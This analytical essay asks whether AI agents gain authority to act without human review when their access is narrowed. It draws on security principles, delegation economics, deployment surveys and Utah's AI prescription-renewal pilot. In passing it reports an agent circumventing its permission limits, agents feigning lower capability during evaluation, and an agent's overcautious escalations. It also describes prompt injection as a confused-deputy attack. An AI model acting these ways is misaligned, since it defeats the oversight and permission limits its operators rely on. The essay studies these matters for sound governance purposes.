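# Narrower access in exchange for greater authority: AI agents in real deployments

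## The exchange, and what would count as evidence for it

An AI agent is an AI model connected to tools that let it take actions such as running code, sending messages or moving money. An agent can pay a customer's refund, for example, while a chatbot can only explain the refund policy. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools that developers created between November 2024 and February 2026 in public repositories for the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting models to other software. A growing share of those tools make changes rather than just look up information.

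Many organizations that deploy AI agents assume an exchange in which they restrict what an agent can access and, in return, let it act without a person approving each step. Under this arrangement, an agent that can access only the refund system may issue refunds on its own, while one that can access all the company's accounts needs approval. Similar ideas existed in computer security and economics long before AI agents. It is less clear whether organizations actually come to trust their agents this way, or whether they will keep restricting access when an agent that can do nearly anything is commercially appealing.

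### Breadth, authority and job

An agent's *breadth* is the set of systems, data and kinds of action it can technically reach. Its *authority* is the consequences it may bring about without a person approving them first. Its *job* is what somebody assigned it to do, which can be much narrower than its breadth.

Suppose an office wants an agent to book meeting rooms. The office might connect the agent to the manager's mailbox, everyone's calendars and the shared files, but have it submit every booking to the manager as a draft. That agent has broad access and no authority. Or the office might give it access only to the room calendar and let it make and cancel bookings on its own. That agent has narrow access but complete authority within it. The office could also let the agent act on its own across the mailbox and the calendars, or limit it to the room calendar and still check each booking.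 The job is the same in all four cases, so someone who knows only that the agent "books rooms" can't tell what it can reach or what it may do without approval.

Even within a single system, an agent can have access without authority. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) points out that access to a shared calendar does not imply authority to cancel another person's meeting. The paper advises against giving an agent one overall level of autonomy, since the same agent performs both trivial and consequential actions. It recommends separate permissions for reading, reversible edits, outside messages, payments and changes that are hard to undo.

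Authority depends on access in one way. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) gives the example of an AI system that can read a social media site but lacks permission to post, and of another that has permission to post but cannot reach the site. The second system cannot use its permission until someone gives it access. Breadth of access therefore limits how much authority a system can exercise, though an organization can grant less authority than the access would allow.

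A general model can perform many kinds of task, but it has access only to what its permissions allow. One general model can run the room-booking agent, an agent that sorts invoices and an agent that drafts job advertisements, each with its own *credential* (a key, password or token that lets whoever holds it act on a system) and none able to reach the others' systems. A company that buys the most general model on the market may be using it to run a hundred narrow agents, so the purchase alone is not evidence that the company has given up on narrow access.

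Even when work is divided like this, many narrow agents can together have broad powers. Parisel (2026) argues in *A Theory of Least Autonomy in AI* that agents that write where other agents read, or that can message each other, may combine permissions that look harmless individually. An agent with no access to sensitive data may also have the power to approve someone else's access to it. Parisel would count the actions of every agent that an agent can substantially influence towards that agent's autonomy. This measure is deliberately cautious, and Parisel does not claim that every path of influence gives real control.

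### Least privilege, and how permissions go astray

The security half of the exchange is the rule of *least privilege*, under which a program or person should hold only the permissions its job requires. Saltzer and Schroeder listed it among eight design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975). They favored it mainly because it limits the damage an accident or error can do. It also means that fewer privileged programs can interact in unintended ways, and that fewer need auditing when something goes wrong. In their example, an airline lets a reservation clerk make and cancel bookings for passengers whose names he can supply, but might not let him print the full passenger list, so that a police request for the list reaches the right level of management.

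Other principles on their list cover how to apply the rule. Access should start from nothing and grow by explicit permission, because a mistake in a list of permissions tends to cause a refusal, which somebody notices, while a mistake in a list of prohibitions silently lets something through. The system should also check every access to every object. An *enforced limit* is a boundary imposed by software outside the model, such as a missing permission or a spending cap. A *stated limit* is given to the agent in words, and the agent can cross it by misreading, forgetting or ignoring them.

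In this argument, Saltzer and Schroeder were concerned with the size of the damage, and they did not claim that a program should have more freedom because it holds fewer permissions. The exchange adds the claim that once the damage is small, an agent can act without *review*, meaning a person's check of an action before it takes effect. Whether to drop review depends on its drawbacks as well as on what it prevents.

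Least privilege also works only if someone can list in advance what the job requires. The developer of a phone app usually can, because the app has a fixed purpose. A general agent has only a plain-language request, and the next request may differ (Christodorescu, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025, *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing*). Suppose a user tells a browser agent to comment on issue 745 in GitLab, a site where software teams track their work. The agent should be able to open that issue and comment on it, but not reach anything else in the user's account. If the user then asks for a summary of the issue, the agent needs different permissions, and something has to set them when the agent's context already contains text written by strangers. Access is easiest to narrow for agents with a fixed, repetitive job, which may not be the agents that organizations most want.

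Giving a program wider permissions than its job requires can lead to accidents. *The Confused Deputy*, a short memoir by Hardy from 1988, describes one involving a compiler (a program that turns source code into something a machine can run) at Tymshare, a company that sold computer time. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging notes. The compiler also kept usage statistics in its own directory, so the operators had given it permission to write to any file there. The company's billing records were in the same directory. When a user named the billing file as the destination for the notes, the operating system allowed the write because the compiler had permission, and the billing records were overwritten.

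A program that someone tricks into using its permissions on their behalf has since been called a *confused deputy*. Hardy's compiler had permissions from both the user and the operators, and could not keep the two sets separate. Its code was correct until the operators widened its permissions. Hardy's remedy was to replace the general license with tokens that each identify one file and permit writing to it. A user could then pass the compiler only files that the user was allowed to write to.

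In a *prompt injection* attack, an attacker hides hostile instructions in material an AI agent reads, such as an email or a web page, and the agent carries them out with the permissions its user gave it. Surapani and colleagues classify this as a variant of Hardy's confused deputy problem. They argue that a valid credential is weak evidence that the right person authorized this particular action for this task, which is what matters. An agent can't ignore every instruction it reads, because it has to learn how to use a tool from the tool's documentation, which is itself a set of instructions. Christodorescu and colleagues add that if a safeguard refuses forbidden access 99% of the time, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. They describe eleven real attacks on agents and find a breach of least privilege in several, including attacks on Microsoft's Copilot and the coding tool Cursor. Narrow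 access reduces what an attacker gains when hidden instructions work on the model, though it would not have stopped them from working.

### Holmström's delegation problem

Economists have studied a similar bargain inside firms. An owner has the right to make every decision, but the employees know more about the cases they handle and want slightly different things. Bengt Holmström posed the problem in 1977, and *Generalized Delegation* (Amador, Bagwell and Carpizo, 2025) gives its standard form. A principal, the party in charge, fixes a set of permitted actions. An agent (in this literature a person) observes the facts of the case, which the principal cannot see, and picks whichever permitted action suits him best. The principal cannot vary the agent's pay according to the choice, so the set of permitted actions is the principal's only means of control.

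*Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States* (Anesi and Seidmann, 2011) describes Holmström's benchmark case, which shows how large the set of permitted decisions should be. The principal's ideal decision is a number *t*, equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The agent prefers *t* + *b*, where *b* is his bias, and each side loses the square of the distance between the decision and its own ideal. The principal does best to allow everything up to some cap *k* and forbid the rest. The agent then overshoots by *b* when *t* is below *k* − *b*, and otherwise chooses the cap. The principal's expected loss is *b*²(*k* − *b*) + (*b*³ + (1 − *k*)³)/3, which is smallest at *k* = 1 − *b*, for any bias up to one half.

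Suppose that the true losses behind customers' refund claims are spread evenly from $0 to $100, and that only the clerk can see them. A clerk who wants to refund $10 more than the true loss should have a cap of $90, and one who wants to refund $30 more should have a cap of $70. For a clerk who wants to refund $50 more, the cap is also $50, so the clerk pays $50 on every claim and the manager could have fixed that sum without consulting the clerk. A cap discards what the clerk knows about the largest claims, so it is worth imposing only for the overpayments it prevents. The closer the clerk's interests are to the manager's, the fewer overpayments there are to prevent, and the larger the set of refunds the manager should permit.

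Semenov (2012), in *Delegation to a potentially uninformed agent*, calls this result the Ally Principle. Some firms do something similar. Alonso and Matouschek (2004), in *Relational Delegation*, note that division managers in these firms decide on investments below a threshold size and their superiors decide on larger ones. There are exceptions to the principle. Anesi and Seidmann show that when the number of possible situations is small, a slightly more biased agent generally gets a set of higher permitted decisions, not a smaller set. A principal who is unsure of the agent's preferences may also have reason to allow more discretion, according to Alonso, Gan and Hu (2026), in *Robust Delegation*.

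The model fits AI agents fairly well in one respect, because a company that rents an AI system cannot offer it a bonus, so permissions are among the few instruments the company has. The bias term, *b*, is harder to apply. Most present-day AI agents arguably have no hidden agenda, according to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), but they can still act in ways their users do not want. A steady tendency to finish the task when it would be better to stop is enough to count as *b*. Nobody knows the size of this bias beforehand. Bergemann, Koh and Morris (2026), in *Mechanism Design for Alignment and Control*, study a designer who evaluates an AI agent and then chooses its permitted actions, when the agent may pretend to be less capable than it is. If more capable agents are also less biased, the designer can do as well as if she knew the agent's capability and bias exactly. If more capable agents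 are more biased, evaluation is useless and she can do no better than give every agent the same set of permitted actions.

In Holmström's model, then, trust comes first and determines the size of the set. In a real deployment, an organization that has come to trust an agent may widen its access and drop review at the same time, and an observer would see an agent with both broad access and great authority. Such a case would show that agents can gain authority in other ways, but would leave open whether narrowing access also works. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends one of these other ways, relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default."

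### When narrowing pays for authority

A small calculation with invented numbers shows when the exchange makes commercial sense. Each action by the agent is worth *v* = $5, and *p* = 0.5% of actions are wrong. Review costs *c* = $2 per action and catches *r* = 90% of errors. A wrong action costs *H*, which is $5,000 with broad access and $200 with narrow access. On average, an action nets *v* − *pH* without review and *v* − *c* − (1 − *r*)*pH* with it.

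| | Expected cost of errors before review | Net value with review | Net value without review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad access | $25.00 | $0.50 | −$20.00 |
| Narrow access | $1.00 | $2.90 | $4.00 |

The broad agent is worth running only under review, and even then it yields just $0.50 (5 − 2 − 0.1 × 25). If the reviewer caught 88% of errors instead of 90%, it would yield nothing. The narrow agent gets its authority because reviewing it would cost $2 and save only $0.90.

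Review pays for itself when *rpH* exceeds *c*, which here means when an error costs more than about $444. Narrowing access enough to cut the damage from $5,000 to $1,000 would make the agent much safer but would not justify giving it more authority, because review would still save an average of $4.50 per action for $2. Greater reliability could also make review not worth its cost. With access left broad, that would happen once the agent erred less than about once in 2,250 actions, compared with once in 200 in the example.

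The narrow agent earns more per action, but it can do only the work that fits inside its scope. Let *s* be that share of the work, and suppose that maintaining the boundary (writing the permissions, updating them, handling the refusals) costs $0.40 for every action in the workload, whether it fits or not. The narrow agent then nets 4*s* − 0.40 dollars per action of the workload. At *s* = 60% that is $2.00, four times the $0.50 that the broad agent earns under review. Below *s* = 22.5%, the broad agent earns more.

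A company with varied work, where few tasks recur in the same form, has a low *s*. Below this threshold, it has good reason to prefer the broad agent, however carefully somebody draws the narrow agent's boundary. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) formally reaches a related conclusion, that a misaligned but capable agent can be worth more than a perfectly aligned one with limited reach once greater reach changes which problems the agent works on. A company can also run both agents and send the work the narrow one can't handle to the broad one under review. With these numbers, this nets $2.20 at *s* = 60% and beats using the broad agent alone whenever *s* is above roughly 11%.

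The threshold also depends on the price of checking. In *action screening*, a second model or program automatically checks each proposed action, in place of review. If screening cost $0.10 and caught the same 90% of errors, the broad agent would net $2.40. The narrow agent would gain less from screening, and 58% of the work would have to fit its scope before it came out ahead, up from 22.5%. Cheap and accurate screening would therefore give broad agents authority without narrowing them, and would remove much of the commercial reason for narrowing them.

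The calculation makes narrow agents look better than they are in at least one way, because it counts each error separately. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) models errors as spreading through later unreviewed actions. Let *h* be the expected harm of one unreviewed action (the *pH* above), *c* the cost of a review, and *β* the strength of the spread. The best share of actions to leave unreviewed is then (*c* − *h*)/(2*βh*), wherever that lies between 0 and 1. When harm is well below the cost of review, the formula recommends some autonomy but often not full autonomy. With the book-keeping example's values of *h* = $1 and *c* = $2, and the paper's illustrative *β* of 1.5, even the narrow agent should take only a third of its actions without review. At the same *h* and *c*, full authority requires a *β* of 0.5 or less, meaning that one mistake seldom leads to another.

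The error rate is not fixed either. An attacker using prompt injection looks for inputs that make the agent go wrong and for the most harmful action the agent can take. Both *p* and *H* may therefore be far higher under attack than in a quiet trial. This strengthens the case for enforced limits, which hold down *H* whatever happens to *p*. Reviewers' catch rate should also be measured rather than assumed.

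### Three tests

Real deployments rarely come with values for *p* and *H*. They do come with dates, permissions and stated reasons, and these allow three tests.

Evidence for the exchange should show that narrower access came before greater authority, and that people at the time gave the narrowing as a reason for granting the authority. A regulator waiving the need for a doctor's approval on condition that an agent keeps to a fixed list of drugs would be good evidence. If a company drops review after a year of clean results and never changed the agent's access, the agent gained authority because of its record. If a company gave its agent authority from the start and restricted it after an accident, the company has applied least privilege, perhaps wisely, but the restriction did not help the agent gain that authority.

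**Was the limit enforced?** A brochure may describe two refund agents the same way even if one has instructions that mention a $50 maximum and the other uses a payment system that rejects anything over $50. Only the payment system's limit puts a firm upper bound on *H* for a single action. How well agents keep to limits they know only from instructions has to be tested by experiment. If a deployment relies on a stated limit, any authority it gained depends on the model's good behavior, and the narrowness may only describe the agent's job.

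**Did the scope stay narrow?** When a narrow agent works well, people tend to widen its scope. Each addition is usually reasonable on its own, such as another drug on the list, a higher spending cap, or access to one more database so that the agent doesn't have to ask. The agent's authority tends to stay the same, because nobody reopens an approval that causes no trouble. Tymshare's compiler went wrong this way, through a license that somebody added for the harmless purpose of keeping statistics.

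## What deployed agents are allowed to do

Most of what outsiders know about ordinary deployments comes from two studies, one based on answers from engineers who build agents and the other on an AI company's own traffic. In both, the agents had limited powers and people were closely involved. If narrow limits were enough for an agent to be given authority, far fewer people should have been involved.

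### What the builders reported

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 agents and surveyed other builders online between April and November 2025. Fourteen of the agents were in full production and six were in pilots, all with real users. The survey drew 306 valid responses, of which 86 concerned systems in production or pilot use, and the results below cover only these deployed systems. The researchers recruited largely through their own professional networks, and most of the interviewed teams were in the Americas. They looked for agents that had reached users, so abandoned projects are missing. They advise against treating their percentages as fixed estimates of how common each practice is.

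Sixteen of the 20 agents followed a workflow that people had laid out in advance. An insurance agent, for example, always looked up the patient's coverage, then reviewed medical necessity, then identified risks. It had some freedom in how it completed each step but could not choose the steps.

In the survey, 68% of deployed agents (41) ran at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% (28) ran fewer than five. Every question was optional, and only 60 respondents answered this one. Even a random sample of that size would have a margin of error of about 12 percentage points.

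The number of steps an agent can run "until user input is required," in the question's wording, measures how long it runs on its own, not how much authority it has. The lowest category includes both an agent that searches four documents, answers a question and waits for the next one, and an agent that stops after four steps to have a payment approved. An agent might also move money in its first step, or read logs for a thousand steps without changing anything.

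Of the teams interviewed, six gave their agents read-only access. One of these agents diagnosed faults in running software and proposed a plan, and engineers decided what to carry out. Three teams kept the agent in a *sandbox*, an isolated environment where its changes can't affect the live system. One team built a layer of simplified commands between the agent and the production tools. Another tried to limit the agent to the user's permissions, but found that it could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions.

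The teams restricted what their agents could change more than what they could read. Of the 29 survey respondents who described how their agent handled data, 69% said it retrieved confidential or sensitive information.

Read-only access limits the damage an agent can do, but it also takes away nearly all of the agent's authority. If a refund agent can only recommend refunds, a person still has to issue every one, however reliable the agent is. To trade narrower access for greater authority, an organization has to let the agent act but limit the size of its actions, for example by capping refunds at $50. The six read-only agents are good evidence that organizations restrict access, but they aren't failed attempts at this trade, because their design leaves the action to a person.

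The agent that came closest to trading narrower access for greater authority moved code to newer versions of Spark, a system for processing large amounts of data. It was the only one of the 20 agents that could explore without a set workflow, and only in a sandbox. Pan and colleagues also describe a code-migration agent, apparently the same one, that tests its changes in a copy of the real system. Its code is merged only if it passes software checks, and they mention no person approving each change. But they do not report that the team once required such approval and dropped it, or that the sandbox was the reason for the agent's freedom. The reason could equally be that code is easier to check than most work, since a test suite soon shows whether it runs.

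Some other teams reduced review without changing access. In seven of the 20 cases, a second model graded the agent's answers during operation. Answers above a confidence threshold went through automatically, and the rest went to an expert. People also checked a sample of the confident answers, for example 5%. This is close to action screening, and it gave the agents some authority because a cheaper check replaced part of the expert's review. Pan and colleagues describe no team that cited narrower access as its reason for removing review.

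### A million actions, scored by a model

*Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), by Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, covers individual actions rather than builders' accounts. It uses a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from Anthropic's public API, which customers' software uses to access Claude. A *tool call* is one use of a tool, such as running a command or sending a message.

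Privacy rules kept Anthropic's researchers from inspecting the underlying data, so Claude did the scoring. For each call, Claude read the surrounding instructions and conversation and gave two scores from 1 to 10. A risk score of 1 meant that an error would have no consequences, and 10 meant that it could cause substantial harm. Low autonomy meant that the agent seemed to be following explicit human instructions, and high autonomy meant that it was operating independently. Claude had no fixed criteria for each score, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for judging any one of them. Anthropic then grouped similar calls into clusters and averaged the scores in each. These are some of the clusters at the extremes:

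| What the agent was doing | Average risk | Average autonomy |
|---|---|---|
| Checking that a system is running normally | 1.1 | 8.0 |
| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
| Deploying fixes to live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Hiding code that steals access keys | 6.0 | 8.0 |

Anthropic believes that many of the clusters like the last one are security tests, and it can't tell whether the cryptocurrency trades were real.

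By Claude's estimate, 80% of the calls came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or a requirement for human approval. A person seemed to be involved in some way in 73% of calls. Only 0.8% of actions, such as emailing a customer, looked irreversible, though that is still about 8,000 in the sample. Few clusters combined high risk with high autonomy.

This last result is what we would expect if agents were given greater authority in exchange for narrower access, since the most independent agents mostly did things that could cause little harm. But it would also appear if nobody had weighed autonomy against risk, because the vast majority of actions in the sample were low-risk. If, for example, 5% of clusters were high-risk and 20% were high-autonomy, with no connection between the two, only 1% would be both. Anthropic also excluded clusters with too few calls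 or customers, which is where the most unusual deployments would be.

The risk score also reflects only what the agent did, not what else its credential would have allowed. Listing the files in a folder is a harmless call, even if the agent holds an administrator's password. The scores therefore don't measure how broad an agent's access was, and many of the low-risk actions may have come from agents with very wide access.

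The published percentages put rough bounds on how many calls had a safeguard but no human involvement, which is what a successful exchange would produce. If 80% of calls had a safeguard and 73% involved a person, then between 7% (80 − 73) and 27% (100 − 73) fit that description. These would include calls by any agents that had gained authority by giving up access, along with calls by agents that had other safeguards or had never been under review. The range may be too low because Claude sometimes classified calls as involving a person when none was involved, or too high because some customers check an agent's work later, where Anthropic can't see it.

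A person can be involved in a decision without reviewing the agent's choices. In Anthropic's randomized trial *How AI agents shape experts' judgment calls* (2026), 50 professional analysts each carried out a statistical analysis with an AI agent. In 86% of cases, they chose the option that the researchers had randomly assigned the agent to favor. People who nominally make the decision may therefore leave much of it to the agent.

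People were involved less often in complex work. Claude detected a person in 87% of calls on the simplest tasks, such as editing a line of code, and in 67% of calls on highly complex ones, such as writing a compiler. One likely reason, according to Anthropic, is that approving every step becomes less practical as the steps multiply. If so, the agent gains authority because review takes so much time, whether or not anybody has narrowed its access. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) found that even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produced.

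All these figures are shares of actions, so a coding agent that makes 300 calls to finish one job counts a hundred times as much as a refund agent that makes three. Software engineering accounted for nearly half of the calls. The sample also dates from late 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic later analyzed about 400,000 sessions of its coding tool, Claude Code, and its *Working with AI* (2026) draws on interviews at 58 companies, but neither study repeats the tool-call measurement. The interviews and survey by Pan and colleagues were published in 2026 but are as old as the tool-call sample.

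### Why review survives narrowing

Many organizations both restrict their agents' access and keep people involved, so narrower access alone does not lead to greater authority. One reason may be that these organizations have not narrowed access enough. In the earlier calculation, review was still worth its cost after the damage from an error fell from $5,000 to $1,000. Other explanations have little to do with how much access the agent has.

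**Unreliable models.** Ritchie, Mehta and colleagues (2026) think that agents' mistakes help explain the ten-step limits that Pan and colleagues found. In *The Hierarchy of Agentic Capabilities*, they tested models as customer support agents for a simulated retailer of computer parts. The best model in December 2025, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, failed about 40% of the 150 tasks. When the older GPT-5 had to find support tickets that belonged under "returns," it missed one from a customer who wanted a refund for a package that had already arrived.

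Compounding errors are one reason to limit how many steps an agent takes. If an agent gets each step right 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it completes 10 steps without a mistake 60% of the time and 20 steps 36% of the time. At 99.5% per step, it could complete about 100 steps with the same 60% chance of making no mistakes. If unreliability is the main reason for the limits, they should loosen as models improve, even where access stays the same.

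Anthropic argues that models could already handle more autonomy than people gave them. Its evidence is that the longest uninterrupted runs in Claude Code grew steadily in late 2025, without jumping when a new model came out. Anthropic sells access to these models, so it has a commercial interest in this conclusion.

People may keep approving an agent's actions out of habit, because the product or the old procedure requires it. Many of the workflows that Pan and colleagues studied were existing business processes that a team had adapted for an agent, and the team may have kept a sign-off only because the old process had one. Claude Code also requires approval of each action by default, though experienced users often turn this off. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats autonomy as a design decision, separate from what the model can do and where it operates,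 and a company may make that decision out of habit.

**Liability.** A company may want a named person to be answerable for each decision. The survey by Pan and colleagues offers some evidence against this. It placed liability under "transparency and governance," which only one of the 29 respondents who ranked their challenges (3%) put first. Technical performance, which includes reliability, came first for 38%. But the respondents were mostly engineers, ranking what mattered for development and deployment. If a company's lawyers had insisted on human approval, its engineers might have treated that as a fixed requirement and ranked something else first.

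Some organizations may see limits on agents as a first stage and intend to grant authority later, once an agent has proved reliable. Teams told Pan and colleagues that they release agents to their own employees first, because errors there do less harm and experts are available to correct them. Several teams were also experimenting with letting agents choose their own next steps. However, in the full survey, which included prototypes and research systems, agents ran for more steps than the deployed ones did. This suggests that agents may lose autonomy on the way to production, although the comparison is between different systems. Pan and colleagues think human involvement could last as a deliberate design feature.

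Both studies are cross-sectional, so they did not follow any agent through a change. Each of these explanations predicts what the studies found: restricted agents with a person nearby. The explanations differ only in what would end review, which could be a better model, a new default setting, a contract that moves the blame elsewhere, or a year of clean results. If agents can gain authority in exchange for narrower access, narrowing their access could also end review.

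A larger survey of the same kind would not show whether narrowing an agent's access makes review less necessary, because an organization that distrusts an agent is likely to both restrict its access and review its actions. The survey could find more review of narrow agents than of broad ones even if narrowing access does reduce the need for review. Pan and colleagues are now working on direct audits of deployed systems, which could record agents' actual permissions instead of relying on builders' descriptions. To test whether agents gain authority when their access is narrowed, the auditors would have to audit the same agents before and after their permissions changed.

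## Medical decisions from a fixed list: prescription renewals in Utah and automated eye screening

Since January 2026, an AI agent built by the health technology company Doctronic has handled prescription renewals for Utah residents. The agent can renew only drugs on a closed list, and in exchange, Utah's contract with Doctronic sets out steps by which physicians are to stop checking each decision. The contract, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), was signed in October 2025 despite being titled a draft. The Office runs a *regulatory sandbox*, a program in which the state suspends certain rules for one company for a limited time to see whether the rules should change.

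In its proposal, which is part of the contract, Doctronic gives the job's narrow scope as a reason for leniency. It describes routine refills "on a limited basis" as a lower-risk encounter that could therefore "be subject to lower regulatory scrutiny." The limits were also set before the system received any authority, so the agreement meets the first test for evidence of the exchange, at least on paper.

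### What the state waived, and for which drugs

Utah allows only licensed professionals to prescribe. The state's licensing division agreed not to enforce that rule against Doctronic's agent while the company complies with the contract. It also agreed not to discipline physicians merely for being the named prescriber on the agent's renewals, provided they do not deal with the patient directly. A third waiver releases the agent from a telehealth provider's duty to keep a medical record and make it available to the patient. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Frequently Asked Questions* describes the licensing standards for responsible clinicians as "untouched," which is hard to reconcile with the waiver for named prescribers.

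To get a renewal, a patient verifies their identity through an outside service and photographs the pill bottle or its label. The agent reads the drug and dose from the photograph and checks them against Surescripts, a network that holds prescription records. It then asks the patient whether the drug is working, and about side effects, allergies, other medicines and recent health changes. If the answers fit clinical guidelines, it can approve a supply of 30, 60 or 90 days. It must pass the case to a physician if the information conflicts, the case is complex or something suggests a complication. The patient or the pharmacist can also ask for a physician. The service costs $4, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026).

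The agent may not start a new drug, change a dose or renew anything that is not on the list. The list covers common treatments for conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes and depression, as well as contraceptives. It excludes controlled substances. *Utah's Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026) gives a count of 192 drugs, while the state usually says about 190. Patients can renew only a limited number of times before they must see a clinician.

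The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's May *Policy Memorandum* (2026) adds that the list leaves out injectables, short courses of antibiotics and drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring. The last exclusion is doubtful, because the list includes the thyroid drug levothyroxine and the heart-failure drug sacubitril-valsartan, both of which, as Nonalgorithmic points out, need blood tests to be used safely. The memorandum itself proposes that patients on the blood thinners apixaban and rivaroxaban have current laboratory results on file before a renewal. A fixed list can therefore still include drugs for which a wrong renewal would do serious harm.

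It is less clear how far software enforces the list. The contract forbids Doctronic to renew unlisted drugs but does not describe what stops the agent from doing so. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, a status page from about three months into the pilot, reports "hard stops" against dispensing controlled substances. It also reports that outside testers who attacked the system found potential vulnerabilities, though the Office thought harm to typical users was unlikely. Pharmacists are another barrier outside the model, because every renewal reaches them labeled as the work of an AI system.

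### From full review to a sample

Schedule B of the contract sets out three phases:

| Phase | Patients | What physicians check |
|---|---|---|
| One | The first 250 | Every renewal decision, before anything goes to the pharmacy |
| Two | The next 1,000 | Every renewal decision, afterwards |
| Three | All later patients | 5–10% of renewals each month, afterwards |

A check made after the pharmacy receives the prescription can catch a pattern of errors, but it may come too late for the patient concerned. The agent therefore gains its authority at the start of phase two, even though physicians would still review every case. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes the company as sampling 10% of cases in phase two, but the contract requires a check of all 1,000 patients' renewals.

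The contract names the measures for judging each phase, such as how often physicians agree with the agent, but sets no pass marks. A company could in principle reach 250 patients with any rate of agreement and still argue that it had met the terms. The Office has since tightened the rule so that each group of medications advances separately, and only after 250 prescriptions in that group have been filled and the Office has given its approval.

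In July, *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (Perrone, 2026) reported for the Associated Press that physicians were reviewing all the refill orders and that Doctronic expected to move to full automation soon. Other coverage gave the impression that the agent could already renew prescriptions without a doctor. Medical Economics (2026) reported in January that Utah was letting an AI system approve some renewals "without a physician signing off," and the subtitle of Constantin's *Utah's AI prescription pilot alarms its medical board* (2026), published the same day as the Associated Press article, described renewals without a doctor.

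The most recent figures suggest that nearly all of the list was still in phase one at the end of September. Reporters from the Utah Investigative Journalism Project obtained data, summarized by Nonalgorithmic, showing 2,317 refill requests from January through September, of which the AI completed fewer than 600. If only completed renewals count toward the threshold, at most two groups of drugs could have reached 250. Under the original rule, the whole list might well have moved to phase two by then. The state therefore prolonged review for an agent whose access had not grown, the opposite of what we would expect if narrow access alone earned greater authority.

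The agreement was due to end in October 2026. It allowed one extension of up to 12 months, although the Office now describes two as possible. The Office's *Frequently Asked Questions* treated any continuation as undecided. On December 1, Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) described the pilot as running under such an agreement. This implies that the state extended the agreement, but the article does not mention an extension.

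### How often physicians agreed

In May, the state published results from the first five months. The agent recommended renewal in 72% of cases and sent the other 28% to a physician. When it recommended renewal, the first physician agreed 91% of the time and otherwise wanted more information, such as a laboratory result. A second physician reviewed the disputed cases. In 97% of the recommended renewals, at least one physician found the renewal appropriate.

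Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, so the company was in effect evaluating its own product. Neither Fierce Healthcare nor TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives the number of cases, though Fierce Healthcare calls the sample small. The number can't exceed the nine-month total of 2,317 requests, and it is probably far lower, since the AI completed only about a quarter of those requests. The reports do not explain what happened to the rest, but some patients may have given up or failed the identity check.

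The 97% figure also has a problem, which is that a second opinion could only raise the agent's score. A second physician could overrule the first's disagreement with the agent, but no second physician reviewed the 91% of renewals that the first had accepted. The 91% is therefore the better estimate of how often one ordinary reviewer would have approved the renewal. Doctronic has publicly cited the 97% as its rate of agreement with human doctors, and has also claimed no adverse events. In the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a slide deck for the medical board, officials reported that physicians agreed with the agent about as often as they agreed with each other. If the independent review confirms this, part of the 9% disagreement reflects ordinary differences among doctors.

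In the nine-month data, there were 13 renewals that reviewers flagged for safety concerns and on which both physicians disagreed with the AI. If these came from the completed renewals, the rate is a little over 2%. In phase one, a physician can stop such a renewal. At the same rate in phase two, more than 20 such renewals in 1,000 would reach a pharmacy before any physician saw them, and in phase three physicians would see no more than about one in ten of them. About three months in, the Office reported that Doctronic had classed the disagreements so far as no risk, minor risk or minor-to-moderate risk, and that it knew of no serious safety incidents. But several hundred renewals are too few to rule out a rare, serious mistake.

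Physicians considered 31% of the agent's escalations overly cautious, or about 9% of all cases. State officials welcomed this caution and wrote that they "aren't rushing" to reduce it. Adam Oskowitz, Doctronic's co-founder, told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more. Tuning would make the agent more useful, but the recorded rate of agreement was measured on the more cautious version. The additional approvals would come from the doubtful cases that the agent used to escalate, where mistakes are more likely, so the company would need to measure agreement again before physicians reduced their oversight.

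Doctronic has a strong financial reason to want physician review to end. The company charges $39 for a video visit with a physician and $4 for a renewal. Paying a physician to spend even a few minutes on each renewal would probably use up most of the $4, so the service may be profitable only if physicians review a small share of cases.

### The medical board's objection

Physicians on Utah's medical licensing board learned of the agreement only after the agent was live. In a letter of April 20, signed by 11 of its 14 members, the Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) recommended that the state suspend the program immediately. The signers argued that a refill is a clinical decision, at which a physician adjusts doses, looks for side effects and new interactions, and checks that the drug still works. A patient who keeps renewing without that assessment could stay on an outdated treatment for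 years. In the board's view, the state had misjudged the task, because limiting the list of drugs did not reduce the judgment that each renewal requires.

The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) listed the limits on the agent's scope, but its reason for letting the pilot continue was that a physician was still reviewing every decision. That reason applies only to phase one. The board had objected to the prospect of physician review ending, and the response leaves open whether the same limits would be enough without it. Officials said the agent must demonstrate consistent safety before that review ends, and they have since set up a joint working group with the board.

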